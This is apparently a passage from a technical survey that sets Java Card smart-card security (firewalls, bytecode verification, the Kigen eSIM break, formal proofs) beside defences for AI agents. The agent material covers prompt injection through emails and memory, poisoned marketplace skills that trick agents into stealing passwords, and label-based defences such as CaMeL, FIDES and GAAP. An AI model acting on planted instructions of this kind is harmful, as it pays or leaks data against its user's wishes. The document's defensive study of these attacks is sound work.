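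Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. If new data z comes from x and y, its label is the join of theirs:

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

The join keeps the restrictions of both sources. The result is untrusted if either source is, and only people who may read both sources may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

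Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels with the tool's policy. For a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the call passes if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument aᵢ

Here ℓ is the label of the context window that produced the call, ℓᵢ is the label of an argument, and each π is the strictest label that the policy accepts. The symbol ⊑ means "no more restricted than".

Kolluri and colleagues use two main policies. "Trusted action" permits a call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context, and it can also require particular arguments to be trusted. "Permitted flow" allows data to leave if every recipient may already read it. Tools that change something must satisfy the trusted-action policy, while tools that send data out can satisfy either policy. The table applies these rules to the travel assistant.

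| Proposed call | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the invitation to the user's partner, as the user asked | The model has not read the invitation, and the user named the recipient | Allowed as a trusted action |
| Pay a €300 deposit mentioned in the invitation | The model has read the invitation, so the context is untrusted | Blocked |
| Send a summary of the mailbox to an address in the invitation | The context is untrusted, and the recipient may not read the emails | Blocked |
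| Send a summary of a shared document to a colleague who can already open it | The context is untrusted, but the recipient may read the source | Allowed as a permitted flow |

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES both build on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern. One model, the planner, plans the task and calls tools, but it sees only names for untrusted data, such as `x1`. A second, quarantined model can read the data but cannot call tools. To email a document, the planner can put `x1` in the call, and ordinary code substitutes the text without showing it to the planner.

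Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It separates planning from untrusted data in four steps:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a program for the task.
2. The system runs the program and stores tool results in labelled variables.
3. If the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it into another variable.
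4. The system checks the labels before each tool call.

Text in an email can change a value but cannot add a step to the plan, as with the fixed plans of Li and colleagues. Kolluri and colleagues note that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner choose its next step after each tool call. In outline, it works like this:

```text
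context = the user's request, labelled trusted
repeat:
    action = planner model's reply to context
    if action is a final answer: return it
    replace variable names in action with their values and labels
    if the labels break the tool's policy: block the call
    otherwise: run the tool and label its result
    if the result would make the context's label stricter:
        store it in a new variable and add only the name to context
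    otherwise: add the result to context
```

The planner can get information from a variable in two ways. It can query the quarantined model and require the answer to fit a set format, such as a date or a choice from a list. FIDES records the format in the label, so a policy can restrict a yes-or-no answer less than free text. The planner can also read the whole variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label, and the policy blocks many later actions.

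Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures usefulness and security in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office work. Each task has a user request, a set of tools and a test of whether the agent completed it. To test security, the benchmark plants instructions in emails, files and web pages that the agent reads.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the benchmark. Without the policy checks, practical attacks worked on every planner in the tests, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables was not enough to stop them. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 model. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

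These results depend on correct labels and policies. Both systems also trust the user, the planner model and the tools, including the tools' descriptions. They protect the travel assistant from a hostile invitation, but if the operator installs a malicious travel skill as part of the agent's instructions, they treat the skill's text as trusted from the start.

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce safety rules and explicit secrecy, which they consider sufficient against most practical prompt injections. Explicit secrecy covers data that a program copies or computes into an output, but not everything an observer can infer from whether a call took place. The car-rental applet used such an inference to learn that the purse's table was nearly full.

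### Usefulness and human approval

Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier defences of this type, including CaMeL and FIDES, reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The loss is greatest when the right action depends on untrusted data. For example, an agent can forward an email without reading it, but it has to read a to-do list to carry it out.

They argue that this comparison underrates the defences. The protected agents had to finish without help, while the researchers counted every action of the undefended agent as if a person had approved it. In practice, many agents ask for approval before they take consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals:

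TCR@k = |{i : task i is completed and vᵢ ≤ k}| / n

Here n is the number of tasks, and vᵢ is the number of calls in task i that break the policy and so need approval. TCR@0 is the share of tasks completed without any approval.

Their own agent, Prudentia, adds planning rules to FIDES. The planner sees the labels and policies, and it must explain why it needs a variable before reading it. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. In one of their examples, an email contains ten chores, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions separately.

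The table gives the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini model. The basic agent requests approval for every consequential action.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With the o4-mini model and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES, but needed about half as many approvals. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. The attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. WASP suits this design particularly well because its two ordinary tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, do not require the planner to read untrusted text.

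The researchers assumed that people would reject any harmful action they were asked to approve. Endorsement makes this assumption riskier. If the user endorses the travel invitation and misses a hidden request for a deposit, the request becomes trusted along with the date and address, and the assistant can make the payment without asking again. Approving each payment takes more effort but gives the user another chance to notice the account number.

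### Tracking disclosures across tasks

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) focuses on keeping the user's data private. Its system, GAAP, does not trust the model, the user's prompt or any text the agent reads. The user stores private items, such as a passport number, in a database and refers to them by name. The planner writes code that uses these names, and GAAP tracks each item as the code runs.

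When the agent is about to call an outside service, GAAP works out who would receive each item. For instance, an email reveals its contents to the mail provider as well as the recipient. GAAP relies on notes about each tool, which developers would write and publish for others to inspect. If the user has already allowed those recipients to have the item, the call proceeds. Otherwise GAAP asks the user and saves the answer for later tasks.

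GAAP also keeps a log of what the agent has disclosed. Suppose the travel assistant gives an airline the user's passport number to check in for a flight. In a later task, the user asks the assistant to send the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, so GAAP labels anything the airline returns with every private item the airline has received. It then checks whether the friend may have those items. CaMeL tracks labels only within one program, and FIDES and Prudentia only within one task, so none of them would have a record of the earlier disclosure.

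In the tests, GAAP blocked every attack that tried to disclose private data, including some that succeeded against other recent systems. It lowered the task completion rate by up to 10%. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planner write more code after seeing earlier results.

The log resembles the Java Card analysis of flows from the purse through the airline's applet. An issuer can analyse that applet because its code has to be on the card, but the log cannot follow data inside the airline's systems. If the airline passes the passport number directly to a car-rental company, the transfer involves no call that GAAP could intercept. GAAP also protects only confidentiality, so if the user has allowed the payment company to receive their card details, a planted instruction could still cause an unwanted payment through that company.

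### Labels for text that a model has mixed

If an applet runs `total = price + fee`, the result depends on two variables, and a monitor can give it the join of exactly those two labels. A model's output comes with no record of which parts of the context window influenced it, so the safe default is to give it the join of every label in the window. Once the travel assistant has read an untrusted invitation, even an unrelated payment to the user's dentist counts as untrusted.

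*Sightline* (2026) calls these unnecessary restrictions "label creep". Variables help avoid them, because text the planner has not read does not affect its context. But when the quarantined model extracts a date from the invitation, the date keeps the invitation's untrusted label, even if the attacker did not tamper with it.

Some newer systems try to estimate which inputs influenced an output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares one such system, NeuroTaint, with FIDES. In 140 scenarios where the untrusted data did not influence the action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. In 40 scenarios where outside data affected which action the agent took, NeuroTaint detected 37 flows and FIDES detected 17. But in 14 further scenarios with several sources on similar topics, NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow every time, compared with nine times for FIDES. Text about the same subject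 can be mistaken for a source even if the model did not use it.

Sightline also keeps only the labels of inputs that appear to flow into a call. On AgentDojo, it removed significantly more label creep than six of the seven methods it was compared with. Under a policy like FIDES's, it let none of 34 attack calls through. However, it dropped some labels that belonged to attacks, and an attacker who knows about the estimator can look for wording that it misses. The cautious join causes more false alarms, but it does not depend on an estimate of what the model used.

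The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* identifies faster tracking and sound rules for relaxing labels as practical needs. A bank could safely let its agent tell a caller that a payment has arrived without revealing the rest of the account, but someone has to decide which answers are harmless. Java Card's designers left such decisions to the programmer of each shared method.

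### Memory as a delayed channel

Memory can carry an instruction from one task to another after the agent has discarded the context window. Suppose the travel assistant reads an emailed invitation with the hidden sentence "deposits for this organiser always go to the following account" and saves it as a useful note. A month later, the user asks it to book another event with the same organiser. The assistant finds the account number in its memory and pays the deposit without reopening the email.

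Giving each user a separate memory does not prevent this, because the assistant saved and used the note for the same person. A label on the original email is also not enough if the agent drops it when saving the note. The memory store would have to keep the label, and the agent would have to apply it again whenever it read the note. The agent would also have to label any summary that includes the note, so one untrusted entry could restrict a large part of the memory.

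Jing and colleagues describe memory poisoning as turning one bad message into lasting corruption of the system's state. They cite Trojan Hippo, a 2026 attack by Das and colleagues, as evidence that an attacker can poison shared memory and later use it to steal data or control an agent. They add that recovery is much harder when several agents share the memory, because the operator has to find out which agents have already used or copied the poisoned entry.

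An applet can also store a value and pass it on much later. Éluard and Jensen's analysis can cover such delays by modelling the card runtime as an applet that sends commands in any order. If the airline's applet stores a reference in one session and returns it to the car-rental applet in another, the analysis still connects the two steps. An agent platform has no fixed program to analyse in this way, so it depends on labels that last as long as the data and cover every channel that can carry it.

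## Deciding which code may be loaded

The load-time contracts of Gadyatskaya and colleagues and the applet firewall both protect a card only if every applet's bytecode obeys Java's type rules. These rules stop a program from treating a number as a reference, for example. A bytecode verifier checks the bytecode against them, usually on a computer outside the card, and the card relies on the result. Agent platforms also admit components from outside suppliers, but a skill consists largely of ordinary language, which has no comparable rules.

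### What a bytecode verifier checks

Each bytecode instruction requires values of certain types. For example, addition requires two numbers, and `getfield` requires a reference to an object. A verifier can check these types without running the applet by stepping through each method and recording the type of every value instead of the value itself. If an instruction would receive a number where it needs a reference, the verifier rejects the CAP file.

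Under the *Java Card System* protection profile, the verifier must also establish that:

- every instruction is legal and has suitable operands;
- a method's working stack never overflows or runs empty;
- jumps stay inside the current method;
- no code forges a reference or converts data illegally;
- code respects the private and public markings on classes and their members;
- every reference points to the start of an item of the expected kind;
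- the file is compatible with the libraries already on the card.

Some mistakes depend on values that exist only while the applet runs, so even verified code needs run-time checks for null references, array bounds and some type conversions, as Mostowski and Poll note in *Malicious Code on Java Card Smartcards* (CARDIS 2008).

### How the result reaches the card

Most cards lack the memory and processing power to verify code themselves. The protection profile allows verification at any time before the applet runs, provided that nobody can change the file afterwards. A digital signature can carry the result to the card:

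1. The developer converts the compiled Java program into a CAP file.
2. A verification authority runs the verifier, using files that describe the libraries on the card. If the CAP file passes, the authority signs it.
3. The card and its issuer authenticate each other with secret keys, and the issuer sends the file in small pieces over a protected channel.
4. The card checks the authority's signature.
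5. The installer links the applet to the libraries on the card and installs it.

The loading keys prove that the sender may load applets, while the signature proves that the authority approved this particular file. A card that requires only the keys relies on their holder to have run the verifier. GlobalPlatform, a standard for managing cards, lets an issuer make the authority's signature compulsory.

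The protection profile assumes that verification happens off the card, so it treats the verifier as part of the environment rather than the product under evaluation. A certificate based on the profile therefore covers a card only if its operator has verified every applet. Sun Microsystems warned in its *Java Card System Protection Profile Collection* (2003) that an unverified applet "may misbehave as any application written in native code", which runs directly on the processor without the virtual machine's protection. Oracle recommends off-card verification even for cards that have their own verifier, because a corrupted CAP file might otherwise put the card out of service.

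### How type confusion defeats the firewall

Suppose the car-rental applet owns an array of ten bytes, and the purse's balance comes next in memory. The car-rental code breaks the type rules and treats its array as ten two-byte numbers. The firewall allows the access because the array's firewall context matches the active one. If the virtual machine limits the applet to ten elements without checking their size, the applet can read 20 bytes, including the balance.

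The firewall applied the right rule to the right object, but the applet reached memory outside that object. Other kinds of type confusion can turn a number into a reference or make an ordinary object look like a very long array.

Mostowski and Poll tested how well real cards withstand such code. They used eight cards from four manufacturers, two of which had an on-card verifier, and identified four routes for getting ill-typed code onto a card:

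- **Editing a CAP file** worked on all six cards without an on-card verifier.
- **Mismatched shareable interfaces** worked on five cards. Two cooperating applets used different definitions of the same interface, so a verifier that examined each applet separately would find nothing wrong.
- **Faulty transactions** worked on four cards, including one with an on-card verifier. These cards did not clear every reference to an object after they cancelled the transaction that created it.
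- **Fault injection**, which physically disturbs the chip, remained untested because the researchers lacked the equipment.

Only one card kept out all ill-typed code. The table groups the cards by the defences the researchers inferred from their behaviour. Each card's letter stands for its manufacturer and its number for the Java Card version.

| Cards | Main defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C 211B | On-card verifier, a ban on code that uses shareable interfaces, and a shutdown after certain cancelled transactions | No ill-typed code got in |
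| B 211, B 221 | Type checks at run time | The cards stopped whenever they met an ill-typed instruction |
| A 211 | Some type checks, and array limits measured in bytes | Some ill-typed code ran but did no harm |
| A 221, B 22 | Limits on access beyond the end of any object | An applet could change the AIDs in the card's registry |
| C 211A | On-card verifier and the same ban | An applet could read beyond its own data, including code installed later |
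| D 211 | A ban on code that uses shareable interfaces | An applet could read beyond its own data and use forged references |

The attack on the AIDs is especially serious because a hostile applet that changed the registry could pose as the purse and pass the airline's checks.

Mostowski and Poll concluded that run-time type checks are probably more robust than an on-card verifier, because they work regardless of how the bad code arrived. They noticed no considerable difference in speed between the cards, though they did not separately measure how much time the checks took. The firewall still helped in some cases. For example, it could refuse access to another company's object when an applet swapped one reference for another.

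Most cards in use either accept no new applets or accept only signed ones, so an attacker would first have to get past the loading procedure. In 2025, researchers showed that this was possible on a certified eSIM.

### The Kigen eSIM case

An eSIM is a SIM chip that can download a mobile subscription as software. The subscription comes in a profile containing network keys and sometimes Java Card applets. *eSIM security* reports that Security Explorations, a research lab, broke the protection of an eSIM from Kigen. Kigen's publicity suggests that more than two billion SIMs use its software.

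The lab loaded its applet onto the card through a test profile. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, specifies a generic profile called TS.48 for testing a device's radio. In versions 6.0 and earlier, anyone with certain publicly known keys could use the profile to load an applet. The card did not verify the applet's bytecode, and the loading procedure did not require proof that anyone else had verified it.

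Kigen's virtual machine checked types in almost all of its roughly 180 instructions, but the checks examined only the value on top of the stack and did not track types through the program's branches. They also allowed a universal type that counted as both a number and a reference. Security Explorations reported more than 100 faulty places. The instructions that read and write an object's fields did not distinguish ordinary objects from arrays, which gave the applet access to the chip's memory.

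The researchers extracted the private key for the certificate that identifies the card to operators' servers. They used the key to download profiles from AT&T, Vodafone, Orange and other operators in readable form, using only subscriptions they had bought. In a test on Orange's Polish network, they put a copy of one profile in a second phone. While that phone was on, it received the subscriber's calls and messages, and the original phone received none.

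The GSMA requires eSIMs to have Common Criteria certification at level EAL4+, and the chip's maker, Infineon, advertises a higher level for the hardware. Neither the applet firewall nor the tamper-resistant chip stopped the attack.

Kigen paid the researchers $30,000 and issued a patch, which it said had reached millions of eSIMs. According to Kigen's *Patches Distributed and All Customers Notified* (2025), the patch stops test profiles from installing applets and strengthens the virtual machine. New test profiles leave out the loading keys unless a customer requests them, and then the keys are random. Kigen acknowledges that there is "currently no reliable method to enforce bytecode verification" in these profiles. The GSMA changed the specification in version 7.0 and withdrew the old test profiles. It also issued a first set of recommendations for existing products, *Preventing misuse of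 an eUICC Profile* (2025).

### Two accounts of the cause

Kigen's bulletin attributes the vulnerability to the GSMA test profile. According to the bulletin, an attacker needs both physical access to the chip and the public keys, and most eSIM chips are not vulnerable because they lack exposed keys or cannot be forced into test mode.

Security Explorations regards the virtual machine as the real fault and the test profile as only a way to deliver the applet. Operators and other companies can also put applets in profiles, so removing the publicly known keys does not block every way of loading one. The lab also disputes that an attacker needs physical access. Its test simulated an installation by text message, and it argues that an attacker with the right keys might be able to install an applet remotely.

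Oracle denied that its specification was at fault. In its reply, which Security Explorations published as *Oracle Response to eUICC Compromise Notification*, the company points out that the specification requires verification before an applet runs and leaves each market to decide how to deliver applets safely. Security Explorations had reported similar type confusion in Oracle's reference implementation in 2019 and argues that fixing it then might have prevented the attack. Oracle replies that this implementation only demonstrates how Java Card should work and is not meant for real products.

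Security Explorations used the same kind of test profile and publicly known keys to load an applet onto an eSIM from another manufacturer, Giesecke+Devrient. That card also allowed illegal type conversions, but it had some memory protection and stored the length of an array where the applet could not confuse it with an object's data, so the Kigen attack did not work on it directly. The keys gave access to both cards, but the damage depended on each card's virtual machine.

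A seller of Kigen-made cards told the lab that the cards were safe and that deleting the test profile was normally enough. The lab tested one and found the same faults in the card's virtual machine. Kigen would not give the researchers the patch and offered only to update their cards at its own facility, so they could not examine the fix.

In August 2025, Security Explorations' *Kigen eUICC issue (custom backdoor vs. FW update bug)* reported a second problem, which could let an attacker replace the chip's software without installing an applet. Kigen had not replied by the end of that month. The lab also sent reports to Thales and Samsung. The certification rules still place verification outside the card. *Java Card Multi-Assurance PP Configuration and Firewall ADV_SPM PP Module*, a sec-certs record, shows that Oracle's firewall module, evaluated in November 2025, still refers to the July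 2024 protection profile.

### Skill marketplaces

Anyone who installs a skill faces the same decision as a card issuer, usually with much less information. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites counts showing that one marketplace grew from 15,082 skills in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in 91 days. In June 2026, 77.86% of ClawHub's skills had no stars or comments.

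Several studies have looked for malicious skills:

- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 in a collection of 98,380. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the activity, and the marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The true number may be higher, because the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that an earlier scan had marked as suspicious.
- *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 on ClawHub, including copies that attackers had republished under new names.
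- Pandey and colleagues flagged 338 of 6,309 skills on two marketplaces, or 5.4%. Hacking tools, which can also have legitimate uses, made up about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 607 of 703 malicious skills offered to do a harmless-looking task but first told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. A skill runs while the agent is working on a task, whereas a malicious software package usually runs when someone installs or imports it. The skill can therefore present password theft as a step in setting up an account.

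Marketplaces now scan their skills automatically, but different scanners' results often differ. Xiong and Zhang ran a language model, a code-analysis program and VirusTotal on 61,990 skills, and the results differed on 23,702. Two experienced reviewers then judged 180 skills from a smaller pool of 276 without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, the best scanner caught 61.06% and the worst 21.67%. These figures apply only to that pool, and the reviewers' concerns included privacy and finance as well as malware. Scanners also raise false alarms, which *Context Matters* (2026) proposes to reduce by examining the code repository around each skill.

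A skill can be dangerous even if its author is honest. Pandey and colleagues rated 1,621 skills as having high or critical exposure because of what they could reach, and four in five of those showed no sign of malicious intent. An attacker who plants an email can do much more with a travel skill that can run any command than with one that can only search for flights.

### Declarations and signatures

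The standard skill format lets an author list the tools a skill uses, but the list does not restrict the skill to those tools. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes its confirmation prompt, and all unlisted tools remain available. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills with readable settings declared any tools. Of those 770, 59% understated what their files could do.

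On Android phones and in web browsers, the usual problem was instead that developers asked for more permissions than they needed. Those platforms block an app from using anything it has not requested, so developers have a reason to make a complete list that a skill's author lacks. The contracts of Gadyatskaya and colleagues avoid this problem because the card checks them against the bytecode.

A signature could prove who published a skill and that nobody has changed it since. On the card, the authority's signature also confirms that the code passed a defined set of checks. A marketplace could sign every skill that passed its scanners, but the signature would be no more reliable than the scanners' results.

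A signature also does not prevent changes to software that a skill downloads later. Pandey and colleagues found that 99% of the 2,871 skills that declared dependencies left at least one without a fixed version. A skill can therefore pass every check and later download a malicious update, even though its own files have not changed.

### Why a skill has no type system

A verifier can check every possible run of an applet because each bytecode instruction always has the same effect on types. It can't do this for a sentence such as "find the cheapest suitable flight", because the sentence's effect depends on steps the model generates during the task.

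*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) measured the gap between a skill's text and the agent's actions. An agent followed the instructions in 39 skills and ran 144 commands, only two of which appeared word for word in the text. Of the 144 commands, 34.7% had a kind of effect that no code sample in the skill's document had, so someone who checked every sample would still have missed these effects.

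Pirch and colleagues suggest restricting skills to a special-purpose language that makes their permissions easier to analyse. A travel skill might then consist of fixed operations for searching and booking, and a program could reject anything else. This would be closer to bytecode verification, but the skill would lose much of the flexibility of ordinary language.

In the existing format, a program can still examine a skill's scripts and files. Pandey and colleagues looked for exposed passwords, invisible characters, unreadable program files and commands that download and run an installer. They also checked whether the skill's dependencies existed, but that check cannot detect a malicious package whose name resembles that of a genuine one.

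Another method is to run the skill with decoy files and credentials. *SkillSentry* (2026) performs the same task with and without the skill and compares what happened to the files and services. This separates the skill's effects from what the agent would have done anyway. In one example, a scanner accepted a skill because the skill's documentation described a safeguard, but SkillSentry found that the skill deleted a folder and its contents without asking the user.

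A test run shows only what code does under the conditions of the test. Pandey and colleagues found that about half the skills they studied appeared able to run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox. They also found a group of skills with a setup script that permanently changes the agent's settings. The script never ran during the tests because none of the skills' other files mentioned it.

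### Analysing and sandboxing a tool

A tool is a program, so it is easier to check than a skill. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Brown University combine an analysis of a tool's code with checks at run time. Their example is a tool that is described as only writing a file but also sends the file's size to an outside server, which could be a serious leak for a company with confidential code.

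Their system works as follows:

1. An analyser finds every place where the tool's code can affect files or the network. It summarises these effects in a short synopsis.
2. The developer puts a small sandbox around each operation that needs limits. For example, the sandbox for writing a file checks its path.
3. The analyser confirms that the code uses these sandboxes and cannot alter the rules they receive.
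4. Before each call, the user's software compares the synopsis with a policy for the current task. It can refuse the call or send it with specific limits, such as a folder in which the tool may write.

The analysis cannot determine in advance which file a user will choose, but a sandbox can check the path when the tool tries to use it. Java Card divides the work similarly, with the verifier checking code before it runs and the firewall checking the objects that code uses as it runs. The Brown design would also need remote attestation, a cryptographic proof that the tool server is running the code that the analyser checked. The protected signature on a CAP file has the same purpose.

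The researchers tested a prototype on three programming tasks, each with a legitimate version and one that broke the policy. Their design made the right decision in all six cases. A sandbox that applied fixed rules to the whole server missed two of the three violations and blocked one legitimate task. The analysis alone caught all three violations but blocked one legitimate task.

Six cases are too few to estimate how often the method would fail in practice. The prototype works only with Rust, whose strict rules make programs easier to analyse. Many tools use Python or JavaScript, where the analyser would either miss effects or reject more legitimate calls. The analyser cannot look inside shell commands, databases or web services. The researchers also assumed that a correct policy already existed for each task.

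### An order of checks for a new component

The first step in admitting a component should be to fix its exact version, because later tests are worthless if the supplier can change the files afterwards. Quick checks can then reject components with obvious problems before a full analysis. The table applies this order to the travel skill and any tools that come with it.

| Step | What to do | What it leaves open |
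|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | Confirm the supplier, record a cryptographic fingerprint of every file and fix the versions of all dependencies | A known supplier can still publish harmful code, and a remote service can change without changing the files |
| 2. Scan | Use several scanners and have a person review any disagreement | All the scanners can miss a new attack |
| 3. Compare | List the access that the instructions and scripts appear to need, and compare it with the declared permissions | The model may choose actions that appear in neither |
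| 4. Analyse | Trace what the scripts and tools can do to files and the network | Shell commands and remote services remain largely hidden |
| 5. Test | Run the same tasks with and without the component, using decoy data | Harmful behaviour may need a trigger that the test lacks |
| 6. Combine | Repeat the test with the components already installed | A component added later can create a new problem |
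| 7. Restrict | Grant only the necessary permissions and enforce them outside the model | The component can still misuse what it is allowed to do |
| 8. Recheck | Repeat the earlier steps whenever a file, dependency or permission changes | Changes on a supplier's server may go unnoticed |

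## Proving that the enforcing software is correct

Every protection described so far depends on the software that enforces it. If the card runtime compares firewall contexts wrongly in one rare case, even a verified and signed applet may be able to read the purse's keys. Testers can try only some of the possible cases, but a formal proof covers them all because it derives a property of the software from a mathematical description of it. Researchers and card makers have worked on such proofs since the early 2000s, partly because the highest levels of certification require them.

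### What an assurance level measures

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating product security. A developer writes a security target, which defines the product, the threats to it and the functions that should counter them. The developer can base this document on a protection profile, such as the one for Java Card. An independent laboratory checks the product against the security target, and a national agency issues the certificate.

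The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, determines how much evidence the laboratory examines. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests the product's functions. At EAL4 it also studies the detailed design and the source code, and at EAL6 and EAL7 the developer must supply formal proofs. A higher level gives more reason to believe the claims in the security target, but it adds no protection, since the same firewall could pass at EAL4 and later at EAL7 with no change to its code.

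An assurance level also applies only to what the security target covers. *MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine* (2023), the EAL7 security target for a Thales card, covers the virtual machine but not the applets that come with the product.

Resistance to attack is a separate requirement. Oracle's profile adds to EAL4 the standard's most demanding vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators try to break the product. The plus sign in "EAL4+" stands for additions of this kind. Kigen's eSIM also had to meet EAL4+, but it still failed against an unverified applet.

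### The firewall module of November 2025

Oracle describes EAL4 as "the highest practical level of assurance expected for a commercial grade product". Its November 2025 module requires more assurance than that, but only for the firewall. The module repeats thirteen requirements from the main profile, which cover the access rules and the ban on storing references to temporary objects. Under these requirements, only the virtual machine may change the active firewall context, and only the runtime may change the list of registered AIDs. Applets altered that list on two of the cards that Mostowski and Poll tested.

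For these requirements, the developer has to provide:

1. a formal model of the firewall, which describes its states and operations mathematically;
2. a formal proof that the model has the required security properties;
3. a written argument that the product's functional specification preserves those properties.

The functional specification describes how the software behaves at its interfaces. None of the three items is a proof about the C code on the chip, which evaluators examine using the usual EAL4 methods. The module is also optional, and some of its guarantees depend on assumptions. For example, applets cannot run native code mainly because the profile assumes that nobody loads a CAP file containing native code.

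### From formal models to a card's code

Barthe, Dufay and colleagues (2001), in *A Formal Executable Semantics of the JavaCard Platform*, built an early model of this kind. They used Coq, since renamed Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Their model represents the virtual machine's state as its static fields, its objects and a stack of running methods. Each instruction is a function from one state to the next. Before an ordinary method call on an object, the function tests the firewall's condition:

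allowed(c, o) ⇔ c = R ∨ c = context(o) ∨ entry(o)

Here c is the active firewall context, o is the object, R is the runtime's own context, and entry(o) means that o is an entry point.

Barthe and colleagues then derived a bytecode verifier from the model and proved it correct, though the verifier did not check whether applets initialise objects properly. The model could run real applets, so its results could be compared with those of Sun's virtual machine, but agreement on sample programs does not prove that a product's code matches the model.

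In 2007, Gemalto, a card maker that later became part of Thales, used formal models to get a SIM card certified. The card as a whole reached EAL4+, and the design of its Java Card software was evaluated at EAL7. *About the world-first smart card certificate with EAL7 formal assurances* (Chetali and Nguyen, 2008) reports that the work began in 2002 and that the evaluation alone lasted a year. The software had about 20,000 lines of C, and the proof had over 117,000 lines of Coq, or about six for each line of C, with more than 1,600 theorems.

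Gemalto's team expressed the firewall's purpose as theorems about confidentiality and integrity, and linked them to increasingly detailed models of the design. People then systematically compared the most detailed model with the C code. The team had considered generating the C code from the model, but generated code raised problems of size and speed, and the company needed to certify its existing code. Generating a model from the C code would not have covered every feature of the language. Chetali and Nguyen point out that the Common Criteria did not regulate the link between the most detailed model and the code, and that the informal tasks were the most complex part of the project.

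### Thales's proof about the source code

Thales closed much of that gap by using Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, to prove properties of the C source itself. A programmer writes a contract for each function, stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. Frama-C turns the code and contract into logical formulas called verification conditions. If automatic provers can prove all of them, the function satisfies its contract.

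Djoudi and Kosmatov (2024), in *Retrospective on Formal Verification of a JavaCard Virtual Machine with Frama-C*, illustrate this with the instruction that stores a reference in an array. A simplified version looks like this:

```c
/* assumed:  the bytecode verifier has checked the reference
   before:   the object memory is well formed
   after:    the object memory is still well formed
   after:    no object's header has changed               */
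void store_reference(array, position, value) {
    if (!firewall(array, position)) return;
    write value at position in array;
}
```

An object's header holds the runtime's own data about the object. If an applet could overwrite headers, the firewall might base its access checks on false information.

Some properties concern the whole program, such as the requirement that only an object's owner may change its data. Thales's engineers wrote 50 of these properties, and a tool inserted the necessary checks wherever the code reads or writes memory.

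By 2021, Thales had verified over 7,000 lines of C and proved over 52,000 conditions. By 2024, the code had grown to about 8,000 lines and the number of conditions to about 80,000. Automatic provers handled 99% of them, and engineers wrote scripts for the rest. People also wrote about 40,000 lines of annotations, five for each line of C, and the tools generated another 705,000. A complete check took about five hours. *Towards the formal certification of security products*, from CEA-List, the French institute that develops Frama-C, reports that Thales obtained an EAL6 certificate in 2022 and later one at EAL7.

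The proof still has limits. Thales had to alter some code that Frama-C could not handle. The compiler that turns C into machine code could also introduce an error. Verified compilers exist, such as CompCert, which took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

The assumption about the bytecode verifier matters most for the firewall. If someone loads an unverified applet, the proof no longer applies to what the card does. Even a virtual machine that has been proved correct could then fail to stop the kind of attack that broke Kigen's eSIM, unless it also checks types while the applet runs.

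### What an agent platform has to trust

An agent's trusted computing base is much larger. Many agents run on Linux, whose kernel contains over 90,000 lines of Rust. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) puts that at about 0.2% of the kernel, which implies around 45 million lines in total, more than 5,000 times as many as in Thales's virtual machine. The comparison is rough, because a card also has an operating system and cryptographic software outside the virtual machine, and no single computer uses all of Linux.

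Line counts for agent runtimes and their sandboxes are hard to find. Nanobot's core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines, which makes it smaller than the Thales virtual machine, but it depends on the libraries and operating system underneath. If a fault in Linux can give a tool access to everything, the trusted computing base includes Linux and is large even when the agent program is short.

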